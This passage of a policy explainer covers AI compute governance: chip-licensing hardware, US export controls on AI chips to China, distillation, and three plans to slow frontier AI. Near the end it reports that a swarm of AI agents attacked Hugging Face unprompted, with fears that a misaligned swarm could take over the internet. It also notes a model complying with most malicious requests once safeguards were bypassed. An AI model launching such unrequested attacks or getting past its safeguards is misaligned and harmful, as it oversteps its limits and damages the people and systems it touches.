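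Petrie and Aarne aimed to have flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because the data centres built between 2025 and 2030 might still be in use when governments need the proofs. That target looks out of reach for the built-in version, because Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Who holds the keys

A chip accepts any licence with the right signature, so the most important fact about a licensing system is who can sign. Each purpose requires a different party to hold the signing key and different people to trust the design.

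| Purpose | Who holds the key | Who has to trust the design | How strong the protection must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips to a rival | One government | That government | The owner must not be able to remove the limit |
| Testing models under national law | A national regulator | The regulator and its own companies | Cheating must cost more than complying |
| Verifying a halt | Several governments together | All of them | Tampering must leave evidence that inspectors can find |

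Hardware that only gives evidence needs the least protection, and an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if inspectors visit. Hardware that limits future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before its owner can remove the limit. Ansari compares the lower standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which detects cheating but has no power to switch off a reactor.

China's dispute with Nvidia shows how a buyer reacts when it suspects that someone else can control its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had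 back doors, but the denial could not settle the matter because a customer cannot easily rule out a hidden function in a design that the seller keeps secret.

American demands for location tracking made Beijing suspect that the chips could be switched off remotely, although a location ping cannot do that. A law like the one Foster plans would give Beijing a stronger reason for this suspicion. National-lead advocates may accept that in order to deny China the chips. The damage is greater for anyone who hopes to put proofs inside Chinese data centres later, since the same companies would be offering the hardware.

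FlexHEG's designers reply that several governments could hold the keys. The guarantee processor would accept a licence or an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. Requiring more than one signature prevents one government from imposing rules alone, but the conflict remains. If the United States and China are the only signatories and both must sign, either can shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signature. If one signature is enough, neither can do this, but each can license itself to break the agreement. If a third country joins and any two signatures are enough, that country decides every dispute between the other two.

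The designers offer several ways to soften this. Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for overhauling the system than for changing a number within an agreed range. A baseline ruleset would keep small clusters running during a dispute, but would do little for the owner of a frontier data centre. Petrie and colleagues also propose binding commitments, under which owners lock their own chips into a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so. Two rivals could take turns locking part of their stock, so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once.

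Governments could also drop the limits and keep only the proofs. Petrie and colleagues say that such chips would give states no new coercive power. They suspect that an enforced international ruleset might be less stable than verification, partly because governments could see it as an attack on their sovereignty. However, verification would reveal a violation only after it happened, so pause advocates who fear that a single forbidden run could have irreversible consequences have reason to want more than proofs.

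### Open designs and their limits

Dividing the keys among several parties offers little protection if one of them designed the processor that checks those keys. Petrie and colleagues would therefore publish the guarantee processor's design and software, and let each party compare the published design with scans of chips chosen at random. A separate processor is easier to audit than a circuit inside Nvidia's proprietary chip, but a smuggler might obtain AI chips before anyone attached the processor, unless the two parts work only as a pair. In their 2024 report, they also consider using three processors from different manufacturers, which would vote on each decision so that one compromised processor could not control the outcome.

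Random scans matter because a government would probably not attack chips one by one. Ansari thinks state laboratories could open and alter individual chips, but not thousands of them at a reasonable cost. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw inserted during design or in the factory, which would reach every chip in the production run. The Chinese regulator was asking Nvidia about something close to this.

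Critics also object that any extra processor able to observe everything the chip does gives hackers a new target. Intel's SGX, an earlier attempt to protect code inside a sealed part of a processor, suffered a series of published attacks. Petrie and colleagues answer that a simple, open processor would attract more scrutiny, that it could work without an internet connection, and that its encryption would protect a company's models from theft. They oppose letting anyone trigger the self-destruct remotely, since an attacker might then disable a whole country's data centres.

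The physical protection is less certain. IBM already sells small security processors whose enclosures respond to tampering, but an enclosure for a powerful AI chip would also have to let out around 700 watts of heat. The 2024 report left open whether a government could break the best existing enclosures.

A separate objection is that American chipmakers would lose sales. A buyer who fears that its chips could be switched off has a reason to choose Huawei, and Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules speed up the development of the rival's chip industry. Hardware that worries buyers could therefore help close the window Ansari describes. The direct cost seems easier to bear. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1–2% increase in data-centre cost would be tolerable in ordinary use, and perhaps 5% if regulation required it. Some customers may even want the equipment, because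 it protects their models and data from the data centre's operators.

The last objection is that whoever controls the rules could abuse them. A government could use a licensing system to punish critics, protect favoured companies or watch what people compute. David Dalrymple's original flexHEG idea addressed this with chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules locally and send no information to anyone, so authorities would not even need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could add surveillance.

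In 2025 Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot recognise malicious intent, and nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check it when the owner is determined to cheat. Engineers would need a permanent software layer that was correct from the start to block every future back door. Since nobody should completely trust an untried device, inspectors would also have to visit some of the chips, and they would need a registry of owners and locations to do so.

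## Export controls: denying chips to rivals

Export controls stop the sale of chips, whereas registries, identity checks and sealed processors all concern chips that somebody already owns. Denial, the national-lead camp's policy of withholding chips and chipmaking machines from a rival, is the form of compute governance that the United States has pursued hardest. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted in CSIS, 2025). Supporters also argue that denial helps the pause and conditional-scaling camps, but that claim is harder to judge than whether denial has slowed China down.

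### Scoring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The Bureau adds this up over all the processing units on a chip. MacTOPS is the peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on data sheets. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised speed in trillions of FLOP per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number.

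An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the score is about the same. A chipmaker therefore cannot lower the score by quoting the speed in another format.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
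| H20 | 2,400 | Made for the Chinese market; restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case decisions since January 2026 |
| Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Normally refused |

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. When a model answers users' questions, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so a chip with a low TPP but fast memory, such as the H20, can still be very useful for inference. The Bureau has since added limits on memory, and its newest licensing rule for China sets thresholds for both TPP and memory bandwidth.

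The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Without the density test, a buyer could wire together many small chips that were each just under the TPP limit.

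### Licences, foreign factories and chipmaking machines

A company can still legally sell a high-scoring chip if it obtains a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's review policy largely determines whether one is granted. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for shipments to China. Most other countries on its list got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore treated as a Chinese buyer.

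Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, which American export law would not ordinarily reach. The Bureau extends the law to them through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, the rule covers goods made abroad, even with no American parts, if they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC uses American tools, so it needs an American licence to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer. Foreign companies have reason to comply because they could otherwise lose access to the American technology they depend on. That threat will weaken if other countries learn to make the same tools.

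Controls on chipmaking machines matter more in the long run, because a lithography machine can keep adding to China's stock of chips for years, while a smuggled chip adds only one. The October 2022 package covered such machines from the start. RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the Bureau added controls on 24 more types of equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau also added 140 names to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

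These controls have leaked badly, mostly through legal sales. A bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese chip companies had bought $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in one year, according to GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge*. The committee blamed mismatched rules that let Dutch and Japanese firms sell tools their American competitors could not. Sales to China by the five largest toolmakers had risen 66% since 2022, when the controls began.

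### Widening and loosening, 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration tightened the rules every year, ending with the broadest, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers, required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and controlled the export of the weights of the most advanced models. Countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would receive large clusters of chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Of all the American controls, this rule came closest to one that conditional-scaling advocates could have built on, because it offered compute in exchange for meeting those conditions. In May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

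US policy on chip exports to China then tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that H20 exports breached its restrictions on supercomputers in China, a position that IFP, the think tank that published *The H20 Problem*, had just argued for. The government relented that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 qualified, with a TPP nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had stopped nine months before.

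An exporter must meet many conditions to get a licence. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. President Trump also tied approval to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). None of these conditions requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, although a licence would be a natural place for that requirement.

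Supporters of the H200 decision argued that strict licence terms could protect security without losing the market to Chinese chipmakers. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the White House's AI adviser that he disagreed. Both men wanted an American lead but disagreed over whether selling or withholding chips would preserve it. By late 2026 the dispute was partly moot, because Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

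The latest rule covers chip rental. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau required a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that linked data centres count as one, and that a data centre can need authorisation for chips it already has if it starts renting them to such a company. Operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau still does not treat the rental itself as an export, but by requiring a licence for the chips it achieves much of what the Remote Access Security Act would authorise, without waiting for the Senate.

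The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, citing TechCrunch, equates the limit of 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company could therefore repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months without exceeding the limit. The limit would keep the company far short of the largest American models, as national-lead advocates want, but it would still allow clusters much larger than the 16-chip ones that worry pause advocates.

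The November rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely points of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved companies. American companies building in the first five countries need no licence if they report the type, number, destination and TPP of the chips they ship each month, which amounts to a small chip registry. Another exemption covers chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network. Exporters have little means of checking this use because they cannot see what a customer's chips are computing.

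In the same document, the Bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept a narrower version of its central idea, that some countries outside China should get chips only after a review.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act

Each administration can change export-control rules, so members of Congress want to write some of them into law. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that in early December 2026 negotiators agreed to add two such bills, along with the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill.

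The AI Overwatch Act began as a procedural measure. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a House version that would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution, a process modelled on its review of large arms sales. The version headed for the defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and includes its own provisions against remote access through overseas data centres. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the ban would leave the January policy mostly unchanged.

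As introduced in April 2026, the Match Act would have written the existing controls on chipmaking equipment into law and given the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* If they did not, the United States would have imposed its own rules on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The bill would also have banned those companies from servicing machines already installed in China's advanced factories. The final text keeps a period of negotiation followed by American controls, but lets toolmakers service restricted machines with American permission.

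The servicing provision was the strongest part of the bill, because lithography machines need constant maintenance. ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron keep staff inside Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would be useless within a year if those staff left. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the field engineers are mostly Chinese and could keep doing the work for a new employer, probably at a higher salary. Spare parts are a harder problem, though Chinese firms already offer replacements for some, including the lasers that supply a lithography machine's light. Chinese tools for etching and for depositing thin films are close to the standard that advanced chips require, so a ban covering those tools could mostly win customers for Chinese toolmakers.

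### What denial has achieved

Export controls have had their clearest effect on hardware. Huawei's projected output is a small and falling share of Nvidia's, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Anthropic attributes the gap to China's lack of EUV machines and its inability to make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and American and allied controls target both technologies. Huawei's share could fall even if its output grew every year, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast.

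China also has more AI compute than Huawei's output suggests. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the total was roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would fill a hundred clusters of 20,000 chips, each able to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions.

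The effect on models is smaller and harder to measure. American models lead by an estimated several months, and nobody can observe what the gap would have been without the controls. The most telling evidence comes from Chinese developers. Executives at leading laboratories say they have too few chips and blame export controls. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. People who want to buy chips have some reason to talk this way. But these executives were contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile, and they would seem to gain little from that if the shortage were not real.

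Anthropic argues that the lead would be longer if the controls worked as written. It cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asia. On this view, the gap is only several months because China's developers have largely evaded the controls. A sceptic could accept these reports and conclude that such controls will always be evaded. The November rule will partly test this, because Chinese companies' rented compute should shrink in 2027 if the Bureau enforces it.

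### Rented chips and copied answers

Renting chips abroad was a major way for Chinese companies to get around the controls. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. Much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. But a government can at least identify a data centre's owner and threaten to cut off its supply of chips.

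Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, is much harder to stop. The answers carry over some of what the better model learned, so the copier needs less data and compute. Leading American models are closed, so the copier works through paid accounts, though the models' owners forbid this use. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

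Export controls do not prevent distillation, because no chip changes hands and the questions put to the model look much like ordinary use. The equivalent of a cloud provider's identity check would be to check the identity of everyone who uses a model, which would be far more intrusive, or to limit how much any one customer may ask. Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal and to let American companies share information about them. It is an injured party and has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, but it does quote some support from China, including a former ByteDance researcher who said that laboratories there use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own datasets.

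Distillation probably narrows the lead that export controls protect rather than closing it. A copier can approach the original model, but it has to wait until that model exists, and it still needs chips to train the copy and serve it to customers. Anthropic adds that a tighter limit on China's compute would make distillation less effective, because the method needs a minimum amount of compute to work.

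### Whether a lead buys caution

Denying chips to rivals may help conditional scaling because, as Amodei and Anthropic argue, a comfortable lead relieves the pressure to skip safety checks. Such a lead would also weaken a government's excuse that it can't require tests for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic also points to poor safety practice in China. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American comparison models. A conditional-scaling advocate might reasonably want such developers to have fewer chips.

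The argument's weak step is the assumption that American developers would use a lead to be careful. They also race one another, and a chip shortage in China does not ease that competition. Unless a law makes every American developer stop for tests, the lead can grow without making anyone more careful. Export controls could therefore support conditional scaling alongside a domestic testing law, but they cannot replace one. The lead also has to be long enough, and a few months would barely cover one large training run, let alone a pause to repair a model that had failed its tests. The argument therefore depends heavily on the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

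Denying China chips does little to make its developers careful. Anthropic responds that a large lead gives the United States leverage, and that talks with Chinese experts go best from a position of strength. In a 2024 essay quoted in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies that isolates its worst adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". But a government that expects to fall permanently behind may instead do whatever it takes to catch up, and there is little evidence yet on which is more likely.

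### Fewer governments at the table

Pause advocates have a different reason to like concentrated compute. Scher and Thiergart, in MIRI's 2024 paper on verification, point out that when a few countries hold most of the chips, a treaty needs the consent of fewer governments and inspectors have fewer sites to visit.

This argument supports some export controls, but it is weak for those aimed at China. Two million H100-equivalents are more than enough to exceed any ceiling that MIRI would accept, so a halt needs China's consent however well the controls work from now on. Denying chips could reduce the number of other governments whose consent is needed, by keeping big clusters out of countries that do not have them yet. The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which President Trump withdrew, would have done that, and the licences for South-East Asia and Brazil may do a little of it. On this point,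 the withdrawn rule would help pause advocates more than a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

National-lead advocates also support some chip exports. Anthropic's recommendations include promoting American AI hardware around the world so that other countries do not build on Huawei's, and the Trump administration has the same goal. These exports put more chips under the control of more governments. A treaty might still be able to govern exported chips if they had built-in operating licences, but no chip on sale has one.

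### An industry out of sight

Denying chips to China may also make its own chips harder to count. A treaty inventory can most easily cover chips that TSMC makes for companies whose records American officials can see. If Chinese developers turn to chips from Huawei and SMIC, the treaty's inspectors will depend on the Chinese government for every figure.

There are signs of this already. American Affairs reports that the Chinese Semiconductor Industry Association has warned people in the industry not to disclose technical information to journalists and outside consultants. The article compares this to what happened with high-performance computers, which the United States had also put under export controls for fear of military use. The Match Act could make matters worse by restricting the servicing of chipmaking machines. ASML's engineers service machines inside Chinese factories, which gives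 the company some idea of how heavily the factories use them. ASML would not simply hand its service records to a treaty body, but they would be among the few outside checks on how many chips a Chinese factory could have made. Allowing servicing by permission preserves more of these records than the original ban on servicing would have.

Anthropic replies that the controls did not create this industry. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before October 2022, and would presumably want its own chips whatever Washington did. That is a fair point, but the controls may still have made more Chinese companies willing to buy from Huawei. They also give a government already inclined to secrecy more reason for it, because its rival uses published details to draft the next restriction. The hidden supply is equal to a few per cent of Nvidia's output, which is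 a minor problem for anyone worried about who leads but a serious one for a treaty with a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

### The charge against compute governance

The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay goes further and holds the field itself partly responsible for the controls. It traces them to "compute governance", which it defines as the claim that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development, and to Washington's enthusiasm for choke points, meaning technologies that a few allied countries dominate and can withhold.

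The essay supports this with a history of people and money. It credits AI safety researchers, including those who wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, with making compute a central concern. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, became a major donor to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Several people from that centre then joined the White House and the Commerce Department and shaped the Biden administration's controls. The essay argues that, in the process, a worry about misuse by anyone narrowed into a policy against one country.

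The essay's main objection is that American policy harms safety by blocking progress towards global guardrails, which cannot exist without China. Blacklisting leading Chinese AI organisations has made it harder for them even to attend international conferences. The essay also warns that if each side believes the first to build superhuman AI will gain a decisive advantage, either might attack the other's data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, where the chips come from.

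The history is plausible, but it leaves open how much the idea mattered. The Bureau justified the October 2022 controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance, and has kept to those reasons since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* treats 2018 as the turning point in American policy towards Chinese technology, which was well before the compute-governance literature had much to offer officials. People from the field may have told the government what to restrict after it had already decided to impose restrictions. The essay also concedes that the early proponents wanted to stop misuse in general, and thresholds and identity checks can still be used for that.

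A factual dispute about the Chinese military's ties to AI companies underlies the debate over export controls. The Cairo Review says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If Anthropic is right, the controls would still have a purpose after any agreement on AI safety, and a treaty could not easily bargain them away.

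The damage to trust is easier to see. The Bureau announced the November 2026 rule while President Trump was on his way to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry said the next day that the measures broke understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China had answered earlier controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The two presidents still met, so the controls have not made talks impossible. But because of them, China would come to a verification treaty suspecting, with some reason, that a list of its chips would help the United States target them.

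The Cairo Review proposes loosening controls on inference chips to build confidence. Like Amodei's bargain, the proposal treats access to chips as something to trade. Such a trade could serve all three camps for a while if the United States sold China chips in exchange for inspections and kept the best ones back. But the American president would need the power to offer the chips. The Match Act would write the controls on chipmaking machines into law, and ChinaTalk points out that no later administration could then relax them by itself. National-lead advocates see that as the bill's great merit. A negotiator who wanted to relax those controls in exchange for a halt would need Congress's approval.

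## Three complete plans built from the same parts

Whether Washington should trade chips for safety commitments depends on what the commitments are, who checks them and what happens when someone breaks them. Three sets of proposals cover those questions in enough detail to compare. MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has proposed rules to slow American companies first and Chinese ones later. Amodei has set out a programme of testing, slower progress and chip denial. The proposals share many instruments but would restrict different people.

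### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join MIRI's agreement, but they would give control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council sets the budget, approves challenge inspections of suspicious sites and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. It can adopt a new measure only if both members agree, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council can admit more members, though a smaller council can change the rules faster. Most other countries would therefore accept limits they had little power to change.

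Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

The agreement would limit training operations, chips and research. As described earlier, it would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval above 10²². Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. After that, it would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move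 their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Because small clusters are hard to spot from outside, Scher and colleagues would rely on domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers to find them.

Inspectors would watch the declared sites continuously, using cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared work. The technical body could also require slow connections between chips, which would allow inference but not large-scale training. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that such exceptions might make the agreement look unfair.

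The restrictions on research would cover more efficient training methods, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips, advances that would let a smaller or better-hidden cluster do the work of a large one. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be continuing restricted projects. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the leading AI companies employ 5,000 technical staff and that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials could follow the company staff individually, but monitoring everyone who attends the conferences would take far more surveillance.

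Sales of AI chips would normally be approved between members but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the council's consensus, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The agreement would thus keep export controls, but they would separate members from non-members instead of American allies from China.

A government that discovered a forbidden training run would have to report it and stop it. If it refused, other governments could use diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Putting most chips in known places makes that disruption easier. But the council decides by consensus, so it could hardly agree to punish either of its two members. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run parallel efforts to verify and enforce the rules, so in practice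 each would police the other.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider ending it after researchers had spent years building a record of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They think a halt has to cover everyone because an American pause alone might gain only around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

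### Shares of compute, starting at home

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes starting in the United States alone, without a treaty. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August. It proposes measures that the federal government would impose on American companies, though the group calls these proposals tentative.

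Its main numerical proposal limits how companies divide their compute. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. Companies could keep earning money from existing models, and the government would not need to decide how many FLOP are dangerous.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, because most projects do some of both. The group would therefore make companies publish what they do with their safety compute, so that a company using it to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their real production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore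 start with a safety share of about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and then raise the share to about 25%.

Another loophole is that a company could sell compute to an outside firm that generates training data and sells the data back. The proposal would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use.

The compute shares are one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. Another would let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would most slow the companies whose newest models were speeding up their research the most.

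The group's ideal is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group presents this as an improvement on the 75% it assumes, for illustration, at full speed. It acknowledges that the limit is enormously high compared with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It also warns that companies or politicians could bend assessors' judgements more easily than a percentage of compute.

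Auditors with employee-like access would check the shares, with help from whistleblowers. The group mentions harsh penalties for cheating but does not specify them.

China would not be bound at first. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to borrow. That is twice MIRI's estimate of six months, and nobody can test either figure without a halt. If China seemed about to pull ahead, the United States could speed up again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate itself first and then invite China to match it, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

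The international version is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published earlier in 2026 in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which both countries regulate frontier AI together, so neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

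Auditors would not be enough for that deal. The group thinks an AI company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres, but a government might alter the machines or interfere with the supply chain. It therefore wants governments to develop network taps and retrofits that restrict chips to inference. If the two countries made a deal before this equipment was ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

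Plan A also treats research differently from MIRI's draft. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, AI findings would become public so that no country could gain a secret advantage. Governments would auction permits for new compute and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens.

A long slowdown leaves both countries with many chips that they are not using to improve AI, and either could use them to race ahead if the deal collapsed. The group's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", arranging data centres so that each country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts the loss of its own. MIRI's draft relies on detecting a breakout early enough to stop it, whereas Plan A tries to make breaking out not worthwhile by putting the violator's own hardware at risk.

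### Tests at home and chips for allies

Amodei would regulate companies by law and deal with countries through a coalition. His testing law, described earlier, would let the government block or reverse a release, but only over the four risks it names and with protections against political favouritism.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei added that companies must slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly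 reduce the danger, provided developers use it to improve safety.

His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
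3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has committed to the first step, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with evaluators. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Some agreements in the second step would need government support because of legal obstacles, presumably including competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

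The countries in the coalition would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and withhold them from adversaries. Amodei supported the Match and AI Overwatch bills as first steps. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and could later admit other countries that met its standards.

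Amodei and MIRI both propose a club whose members get chips, but on nearly opposite terms. Members of MIRI's club have to give up large training runs and admit inspectors, while members of Amodei's can train large models and are supposed to use them to strengthen their defence. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to ration chips even if every developer passes every safety test.

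### The same company under each plan

| | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | All member states and everyone in them, with pressure on outsiders | American frontier companies, then China and other states | Frontier companies in democracies, and coalition members |
| What officials count | Training FLOP, chips and restricted research | Shares of compute, or the age or risk of models | Training FLOP as a test trigger, then results on four risks |
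| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Auditors inside companies; hardware checks between states | Third-party testers and evaluators inside companies |
| What follows a breach | An end to the run, then sanctions, then disruption | Penalties at home; destruction of compute abroad | A blocked or reversed release; no chips for adversaries |

Suppose an American company owns 100,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the job takes 29 days if every chip works on it.

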